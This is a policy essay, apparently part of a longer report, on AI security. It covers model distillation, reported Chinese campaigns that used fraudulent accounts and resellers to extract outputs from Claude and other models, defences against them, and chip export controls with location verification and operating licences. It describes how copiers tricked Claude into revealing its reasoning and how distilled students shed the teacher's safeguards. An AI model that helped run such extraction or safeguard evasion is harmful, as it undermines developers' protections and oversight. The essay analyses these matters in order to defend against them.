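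In a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the company's board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, while accepting that trade secrets should stay protected. A Californian law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and forbids retaliation. The law covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a problem may have weaker protection. If companies separate projects more strictly, they will need someone outside the chain of command who is allowed to see secret work and hear complaints about it.

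### How distillation works

Companies can choose their employees, but they sell their models' answers to almost anyone. A rival can train its own model on those answers, a technique called distillation. Researchers call the original model the teacher and the rival's model the student.

The copier first picks a skill, such as fixing faults in software, and writes thousands or millions of tasks that exercise it. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers and throws out the bad ones. Filtering is easy for software, because a program can run each proposed fix and see whether it works. The copier then trains its student on the remaining pairs of tasks and answers. For each token of the teacher's answer, the student calculates the probability it would have given that token, and training tries to reduce the total loss:

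loss = −Σ log(probability the student gave to each of the teacher's tokens)

Using natural logarithms, a token adds 2.3 to the loss if the student gave it a probability of 0.1, but only 0.1 if the student gave it a probability of 0.9. Training repeatedly adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss, which makes the student more likely to answer as the teacher would, including on new tasks of the same kind.

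Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. They have an advantage over outsiders because they can see the probabilities the teacher assigned to every possible token, whereas a customer usually sees only the token it produced.

Copiers especially want the teacher's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its final answer, because a student that sees the working can imitate the method instead of having to find its own way to the answer. Copiers can also use the teacher to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek had Claude models do this using a marking scheme. Those grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trying things and being scored on the results.

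Anthropic warns that a student model trained this way is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards, because whoever copies the model chooses which behaviour to imitate. Michael Kratsios of the White House also argued in April 2026 that distillation can strip guardrails, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### The campaigns that American companies report

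Early in 2026, three American developers complained about misuse of their models. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, Just Security reports. Google described a campaign of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the three Chinese companies had used services that resell access.

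Anthropic published much larger figures in a second report in September. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists seven companies in that report: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
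| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | – |
| Zhipu | – | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

Anthropic says Alibaba added the same instruction to every request so that Claude would reveal its reasoning, then used the results to train three versions of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers saw Claude's answers and believed Kimi had written them. This also sent Chinese users' secrets to an American company. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* mentions a query about a person tracked across hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, which Anthropic attributed to a probable member of the Chinese military.

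On 8 September, three US agencies officially backed the accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it excludes the cost of the copied data.

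### The replies, and how good the evidence is

The next day, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, according to National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026). It said American developers had themselves reported distilling China's openly shared models, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press, according to its report in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had also not replied to the February accusations when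 TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

The ministry is right that Americans do it too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train the models of his company xAI. But training on a model that its owner shares openly is different from using thousands of fraudulent accounts to reach one whose owner has refused access. The ministry's reply doesn't address those accounts.

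Global Times' *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in a Chinese state newspaper, criticises the agencies for providing no evidence. The agencies do list models and dates, but some of the dates can't be right. According to the agencies, DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the period they give would still be wrong. Their list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download.

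Anthropic's evidence looks stronger. The company says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. It says it also watched MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw nearly half of the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's launch. However, outsiders can't inspect the logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the findings because it competes with these companies and uses the findings to argue for export controls.

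It's harder to show how much the copied answers helped any particular model. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when the White House made its claim about Kimi K3 in July, many researchers saw no good evidence for it. But Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This makes it likely that K3's training data contained text written by Claude, but Moonshot could have picked some of that up from public websites. The number of exchanges is therefore a poor guide to how much distillation shortens a rival's delay.

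### Defences against distillation

A provider can first check who its customers are by asking for company documents and verifying payment details, and refuse accounts that it can't link to a real person or business. Anthropic has tightened checks on accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups, because copiers exploited those most often. A reseller can get around these checks by passing them and then letting others use its account. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

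The next defence is to look for suspicious patterns of use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs from the agencies' warning, including accounts that run all day without a pause, new subscriptions that reach their maximum usage almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Tens of thousands of near-identical requests across hundreds of accounts, all exercising one skill, suggest that someone is collecting training data, even if each request would look ordinary on its own.

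The number of requests per account can expose some campaigns but not others. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent almost three million requests a day from about 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A cap of 200 requests a day would have forced Alibaba to run about 15,000 accounts to maintain that volume, though it would also have annoyed legitimate customers with heavy workloads. Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, and the requests came from real people asking about ordinary things. No sensible cap would catch that, so the provider has to link the accounts through shared payment methods, timing or technical traces.

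Providers can also make each answer less useful for training. Anthropic normally shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full trace (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek*). The summary tells customers roughly what the model did but leaves out many of the steps a student model would learn from. But this also stops honest customers from checking the full reasoning when an answer looks wrong. Anthropic says that several of the campaigns got around this defence by tricking Claude into revealing its reasoning.

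The agencies also suggest giving suspected copiers altered answers, for example with shallower reasoning or an inconsistent style, or quietly sending their requests to a weaker model. This could spoil a training set without revealing which accounts the copier needs to replace. But NSA, CISA and FBI say copiers already test the quality of the answers they receive. The provider will also sometimes suspect the wrong customer. A hospital that processes its records overnight might look like a copier and get worse answers without knowing why. If the provider openly blocked its account instead, the hospital could at least appeal.

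Copiers switch providers when one blocks them, so providers benefit from sharing information about them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared data on copying attempts through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, since April 2026, according to The Insider. The White House planned to share its own information and help companies coordinate, ASIS International reports, although a commentator in Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked sharing threat information and incident reports second in importance among their priorities for AI security, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Information sharing is one of the cheaper measures here, provided that companies share technical traces and not their customers' conversations.

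These defences haven't stopped the campaigns. Anthropic had recorded 16 million exchanges when it announced its countermeasures in February, and its September report described nearly 200 million. Part of the increase may come from better detection, and neither figure includes campaigns that Anthropic missed. In one encouraging case reported by Infobae, Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced public model, but found the model's defences too hard to get past and switched to the older Opus 4.6. If this is typical, providers can't prevent copying but can push copiers towards weaker models.

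### Release to vetted users

A company that can't control what happens to its model's answers can restrict who receives them. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. According to Engadget, Mythos is available only to participants in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for selected organisations. A copier can't query it by opening an account under a false name, and would have to break into a participant's systems or recruit one of the participant's staff, which is slower and riskier. Having a small number of known users also makes strange behaviour much easier to spot.

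OpenAI restricted access to some of a model's abilities rather than to the whole model. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This approach lets many more people use the model, but they can also collect its answers on mathematics, ordinary programming and everything else it doesn't refuse. The restriction therefore protects one dangerous skill and leaves most of the model open to distillation.

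Anthropic's vetted release protects abilities only while the company withholds them from the public. Anthropic made Fable to bring some of Mythos's abilities to the public, and the US government accuses Moonshot of copying Fable. Withholding abilities is also expensive, because customers the company turns away can buy from competitors. Vetting gives the company a lot of power over which hospitals, banks and independent researchers get the best tools for defending themselves. Vetted release makes most sense for abilities that are dangerous in the wrong hands and that few customers need.

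### Conversations bought from someone else

All of these defences act on the person who asks the question, so a copier can avoid them by buying existing questions and answers. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data vendors, according to Free Press Journal. The original customer may have had a genuine account and a legitimate reason for every request, leaving nothing suspicious to detect. Once the conversation is saved as a file, the provider can't limit, alter or switch off anything. Its terms of service bind the customer who agreed to them, but it may have no contract with a company that later buys the file.

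Developers can train on another company's model outputs without buying conversations from users. In 2023, academic researchers trained a chatbot called Vicuna on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a public website. Vicuna was far from a frontier model, but training it cost very little and involved no fraudulent accounts.

Resale services can produce the same material continuously. Anthropic accuses MiniMax of using an undisclosed shell company to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The operator of such a service could keep a copy of everything that passes through it. Its customers would pay for the questions and supply the variety of real problems that a copier otherwise has to invent.

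*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop but that purchases of third-party conversations are much harder to deal with. A provider could forbid resale in its contracts, sue vendors it can identify and ban resellers, which would raise the price of transcripts. But it can't inspect what millions of customers do with text they are entitled to keep. A buyer has less control over what it gets than a direct attacker, since old conversations may not cover the skill it wants and usually lack the full reasoning trace.

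## Third view: control chips and rented computing power

People who hold the third view would control chips. They expect some weights, ideas and answers to leak whatever developers do, and they want whoever receives them to lack the computing power to make much use of them. For example, a company that buys a file of other people's conversations with Claude still needs chips to train a model on it.

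Chips are easier to control than software because they have to be made in a factory, whereas a thief can copy stolen model weights for almost nothing. Very few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of those, and TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML for its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Officials can also count chips as they leave the factory, but they can't count the people who know a training method. Chips become outdated too, so a buyer who gets round the rules once has to do it again a few years later.

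Nick Brown, co-founder of the think tank Center for Technology and Statecraft, argues in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever* that compute is easier to govern than algorithms or data, the other two things that make AI capable. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, one of Brown's two interviewers, estimates American computing power at more than 30 million times that of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. He estimates that China has the equivalent of about one million H100s in chips of its own design, and that Chinese companies can rent almost another million in South-East Asia. Zakaria calls everyone's numbers hazy. If his are roughly right, Chinese developers can get nearly as much computing power from renting as from their own country's chips, and a policy that stopped only shipments to China would leave that rented power available.

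Chip controls are most useful against training a leading model, which takes tens of thousands of chips. They are much less useful against a small group that wants to run a stolen or open model, because a few servers may be enough for that.

### Export licences

A company that wants to sell a restricted AI chip to China must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS introduced these controls on 7 October 2022 and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

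The effect of a licensing system depends on how officials treat applications. Until January 2026, BIS refused licences to sell certain chips to China by default. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with a review of each application on its merits. Chinese customers could then buy the H200, a chip one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell line, although Nvidia later said it had stopped these sales.

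Congress is trying to make such reversals harder. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, according to the journalist Maggie Eastland. As introduced in the House, the bill would also require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain licences, so that Congress could pass a resolution to block them. A House committee advanced the bill by 42 votes to 2, as Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

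The Match Act would restrict the machines China needs to make its own chips. China imported roughly 90 immersion lithography systems a year in 2024 and 2025. ChinaTalk suggests that if imports continue at this rate, China could approach or reach parity with the United States in AI chipmaking within a decade. An American law alone can't easily stop the Dutch company ASML from selling machines, so the bill would have US officials negotiate with allies first and impose controls on foreign companies afterwards. Earlier drafts would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines already in China, but the bill would now allow it with American permission.

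By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put both bills and the Chip Security Act into the final version of the annual defence bill. Neither chamber had passed that version yet, and its text was not public. Eastland points out that the defence bill has passed every year for half a century, so all three measures will probably become law, though their details could still change.

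| Measure | What it would do or does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bars Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months; restricts remote access | Leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill |
| Match Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking machines | Leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires checks on where exported AI chips are | Leaders agreed to include it in the defence bill |
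| Remote Access Security Act | Gives Commerce clear authority over rented computing power | Passed the House |
| Commerce Department rule on remote access | Requires licences for chips that serve large Chinese customers; adds licences for five countries | In force since 19 November |

### Inspections and company declarations

A licence covers the sale of a chip, but an exported chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the company that will use it, and any of them could divert it (Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers, for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

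The cheapest remedy is to make companies declare where their chips are. Malaysia plans to require its data centres to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Declarations help honest companies keep track of their stock and make it easier to prosecute dishonest ones. Smugglers can lie, but officials can check declarations against other records. For example, they could investigate a data centre that claims to run 10,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 2,000.

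American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can expose a smuggling route, but it works only until someone finds it or moves the chips to another server.

Inspectors can visit a data centre and match the serial numbers on the chips with the export records. This gives good evidence of which chips are there on the day of the visit. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows the date can rearrange the equipment beforehand. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants visits to be random or at very short notice. The Commerce Department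 could do this without changing the bill's wording if it had enough inspectors and the host country let them in.

Researchers at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compared physical inspections with inspections by mail or video, inventory software and several ways for a chip to report its own location. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one kind of automatic location check met all four criteria.

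### How a location check works

The automatic method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server verifies the signature, which shows that the right chip answered, and notes how much time has passed. Since no signal travels faster than light, this time sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

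greatest distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in an ordinary optical fibre. If a chip's answer arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Suppose a company has permission to use chips in Singapore, where the server is, but sends them to Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away. Their answers would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre, so an answer after 10 milliseconds would show that a chip is not in Hong Kong.

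A smuggler could use a faster link than ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and some stock traders use chains of radio masts to save time. A cautious regulator would therefore base the calculation on this higher speed. The answer from Hong Kong would still take more than 17 milliseconds.

| Round-trip time | Greatest distance by ordinary fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light in air |
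|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

Real answers are slower than these limits because cables don't run in straight lines, network equipment holds messages in queues, and the chip needs time to sign. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is. Its owner can add more delay but can't make the chip look nearer, because it can't sign a number it hasn't received. So a fast answer proves that the chip is close to the server, while a slow one could come from a smuggled chip or from one that is where it should be but has a bad connection. The regulator therefore needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be, and staff to investigate slow answers.

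The check is much less useful near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, a distance that adds at most 2 milliseconds to a round trip over direct fibre, and ordinary network delays can easily be that long. A server in Hanoi could show that a chip was in the region, but an inspector would have to find out which side of the border it was on.

The check also fails if a smuggler extracts the secret key from a chip, because a cheap computer in Singapore could then sign the numbers while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Location checks therefore depend on the same protected hardware as confidential computing. A smuggler who can't get the key may disconnect the chip from the internet, but BIS would still learn that a particular buyer's chips had stopped responding and could ask to see them.

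Satellite positioning is far more precise than delay, but delay is much harder to fake, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Someone with a transmitter can send false signals to a GPS receiver. A chip deep inside a data centre may not receive satellite signals at all.

### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require such a method for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Companies might be able to comply through inspections, declarations or signals from the chip, depending on what the department accepts. The original bill of May 2025 allowed 180 days for location verification, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The committee's version of March 2026 gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

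The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other American chip companies, opposed the bill in March, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account.

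Foster has an obvious interest in saying that his bill would work, but Nvidia had already built most of what he was describing. Its Fleet Intelligence software estimates where a customer's chips are by measuring delays between them and Nvidia's servers, as TRT World reported in *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Each chip signs the measurements with a digital certificate from the factory, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*. Developers of the delay method have demonstrated it on H100s, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026).

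On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence and would check customers' sites after delivery. This makes "infeasible" hard to defend, and "untested" is fairer. Nvidia's customers have mostly installed the software to monitor their own equipment, and none of these reports describes a trial against people trying to deceive it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. Tavenner cites one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025.

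The direct cost looks small. IAPS estimated that a system based purely on software would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, presumably not counting the investigators who would follow up its alerts. In September 2026, CSET published a broader comparison. Its researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios and calculated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would be expected to find. Physical inspections never found more chips per dollar than the delay-based check, so the result depends less on the choice of assumptions, though the researchers did choose the range of scenarios. They still recommend a small number of inspections alongside the delay-based check, and Tavenner's interview with one of them includes an acknowledgement that the delay method has serious limitations.

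Critics also worry that a tracking function would give hackers and spies a new way into the chips. In *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law compares the tracking function to the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s. It encrypted phone calls but let officials decrypt them with a special key. The government insisted that Clipper was secure until a researcher at AT&T found a serious design flaw in 1994. The R Street Institute, in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), complains that adding the Chip Security Act to the defence bill has prevented a proper debate about such risks.

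The comparison is weaker for a location check than for Clipper. Clipper was built to let outsiders read private messages, while a location check needs only a signed random number and the time it took to arrive. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that limits what a chip can do. Still, any program that answers messages from outside may contain faults, and Fleet Intelligence also collects data on temperature, power use and configuration. A program that only signs numbers would be easier to inspect than one that also manages a customer's data centre.

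Even a secure system could put off foreign buyers. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which Nvidia denies. If customers in the Gulf or South-East Asia shared that suspicion, some might buy from other suppliers. Independent experts could reduce the suspicion by examining the code, if Nvidia allowed it.

Another objection is that even an accurate location report doesn't show who is using a chip. A chip in Singapore might be running an American company's cloud service, or it might be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, as Tech Policy Press observes in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*. Its location would be the same in both cases, so someone has to check who is using it.

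### Identity checks on cloud customers

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in Malaysia or Thailand without breaking American rules. The rule BIS announced on 15 November is meant to stop this. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in China, so a subsidiary registered in Singapore isn't exempt.

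Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of their maximum speed, these chips would need more than two years to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which the research group Epoch AI estimates took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold therefore makes it very hard to train a leading model from scratch in one rented facility, but it still allows research, running finished models and perhaps training a smaller model on the answers of another company's model.

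A company could try to stay below the threshold by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres. The rule counters this by adding together the capacity of facilities that are networked to share work, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If the facilities are not networked, the company may stay below the threshold at each, but it can't easily use them to train a single large model.

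Enforcing this depends on data centres knowing their customers. A provider first identifies the company that wants to rent, then traces its ownership up to the ultimate parent. BIS expects exporters to obtain records of these checks before they ship. If a data centre can't or won't say whether its customers are directly or indirectly Chinese-owned, the exporter has to resolve that before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Under these rules, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter can't protect itself by avoiding questions.

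The checks continue after delivery, so a data centre that bought its chips for a local bank and later rents them to a Chinese AI company may need a licence for the change. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (Jones Day, 2026) adds that a licence is also necessary when someone uses the rented power to train or supply models for these companies. This should stop a foreign contractor from training a model for them and handing over only the result. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in online shops, are exempt.

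The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted than in most countries. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. Any other company building an ordinary data centre in Kuala Lumpur now has to wait for BIS to approve a licence, even if it has no Chinese customers.

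The rule also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its separate export classification for AI model weights. The Biden administration had issued this worldwide licensing system in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it. American export policy has thus moved from the first view towards the third, tightening control of chips while dropping a control on weights.

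Cloud checks have one advantage over controls on sales, which is that a provider that discovers it has been deceived can cut the customer off the same day, while a company that has sold a chip can't get it back. But the provider earns money from the customer it is supposed to investigate, and a front company with real local directors could pass a document check. Payment records and patterns of use might expose the front company, particularly if it has ten employees and suddenly rents thousands of chips.

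The legal basis is uncertain too. BIS previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, since the provider doesn't send the customer hardware or software. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. A data centre could use this history, which WilmerHale sets out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), to challenge the rule in court. A law explicitly authorising the rule would remove most of the doubt, and Nvidia says it supports one.

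### Licences that a chip must renew

The measures described so far don't stop a smuggled chip from working. If the Chip Security Act passes, the authorities may discover that a chip meant for Singapore has disappeared, but they won't be able to turn it off. According to Infobae, Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and make every chip verify its licence before connecting.

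Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers developed the idea in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They proposed putting a secure module on AI chips that could enforce operating licences and other rules. They argued that this needn't involve backdoors or secret monitoring. Much of the technology needed, such as the firmware signature checks used in confidential computing, already exists.

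An operating licence can be a short signed message that names one chip and permits it to run for a certain time or a certain amount of work. The chip checks the signature against a public key built into its hardware. It also keeps a counter that its owner can't turn back, which stops the owner from reusing a licence. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it gets a new one. The issuer can refuse to renew the licence if the chip has failed a location check or the owner has ignored a request for an inspection.

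With this method, disconnecting a smuggled chip from the internet doesn't help the smuggler, because the chip still needs new licences. An honest owner with an isolated network could carry the licences in on a memory stick, so the method is compatible with the air-gapped data centres that the SL5 draft recommends. If a licence lasts 30 days and a chip would normally work for five years, a smuggler whose licence is never renewed gets less than 2 per cent of the chip's useful life.

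Shorter licences make theft less profitable but make interruptions to renewals more dangerous. If the issuer's computers failed for a week, chips whose licences expired that week would stop, including those in hospitals and banks. To reduce this risk, the issuer could send renewals well before they were due, or let chips run slowly for a while after expiry. It would also have to protect its signing key extremely well, since anyone who stole it could license any number of smuggled chips. A government that controlled renewals could threaten to shut down an ally's data centres during a trade dispute, and foreign buyers would know this when choosing a supplier.

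A chip that needs an operating licence has a kill switch by design, because it stops working without permission. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can answer fears of a kill switch by pointing to the bill's text, but supporters of operating licences have to argue that the protection is worth the risk. Their case would be stronger if owners could appeal quickly against a refusal.

Operating licences also wouldn't cover many existing chips. A manufacturer could offer new firmware for chips that support it, but a smuggler wouldn't install it. The millions of unlicensed chips already in use would matter less only as newer chips made them obsolete.

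### Modules that check what a chip is doing

An operating licence controls who may use a chip, and a more ambitious module would also control what they use it for. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses one of the simpler options, limiting how many AI chips can be connected together. A chip might exchange data at full speed with 63 approved partners and only slowly with any others. A university could run models on such a group, but someone who bought hundreds of groups couldn't efficiently combine them to train a leading model.

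James Petrie, Onni Aarne and colleagues proposed a more adaptable design in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It adds a second processor that monitors the AI chip's work and checks whether it complies with a set of rules. A tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds both, so the owner can't bypass the checks by rewiring the hardware. The rules are software that authorised parties can update, so a chip that enforces an export rule today could later enforce an agreement between states without being replaced. If several governments had to sign each update, none could change the rules alone.

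Such a module could check quantities most easily. It could count the operations a chip performs and sign the total. When training moved from one group of chips to another, the total could be passed on with the partly trained model, so that nobody could hide a large training run by dividing it into small ones. The module could report just that the total was below the limit, without revealing the developer's data or methods.

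The purpose of training is much harder to check, because training a model to find tumours and training one to design weapons both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. A rule against dangerous models would need a test of the finished model that either runs inside the module or leaves a record the module can verify. The rule would also have to be broad enough to catch small but dangerous models without stopping a hospital's research.

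The enclosure also has to withstand years of attempts to open it by someone who has the chip. Like the secure weight module, it has to fit around powerful chips that run hot. Each chip should have its own key, so that breaking one doesn't unlock the others. The enclosure may be enough to stop a commercial smuggler if opening it costs more than the chip is worth. A government that wants 50,000 chips for a secret project might pay several times their price, and it could keep looking for a cheaper method after opening the first few hundred.

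## Fourth view: stop covert projects by agreement or threat

A government may be able to train a powerful AI model in secret on chips that its own companies make or already own, without stealing weights, hiring a rival's engineers or breaking open a sealed chip. Foreign security teams and export officials have no authority over that government. People who hold the fourth view think that only other governments can stop such a project, either by making an agreement and checking that everyone keeps to it, or by threatening anyone who gets too far ahead.

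Supporters of this view point out that a country gains little by stopping alone. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Rival governments that expect this each have a reason to continue development, even if they believe the technology might kill everyone.

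### Limits on training and chips

MIRI's draft agreement would create an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body to keep records and coordinate inspections. Its main limits are on computation. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

| Rule | Limit | Main reason for the number |
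|---|---|---|
| Ban on training a new model | Above 10²⁴ operations | Slightly below what strong models of August 2025 needed, which leaves a margin for better methods |
| Ban on further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ operations | Many powerful models are already public, so governments can't recall them but can prevent large modifications |
| Training only with approval | From 10²² operations up to the ban | Hobbyists won't reach this by accident, and models below it have so far seemed harmless |
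| Chips only in declared, monitored facilities | More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent | Few individuals own this many, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 |

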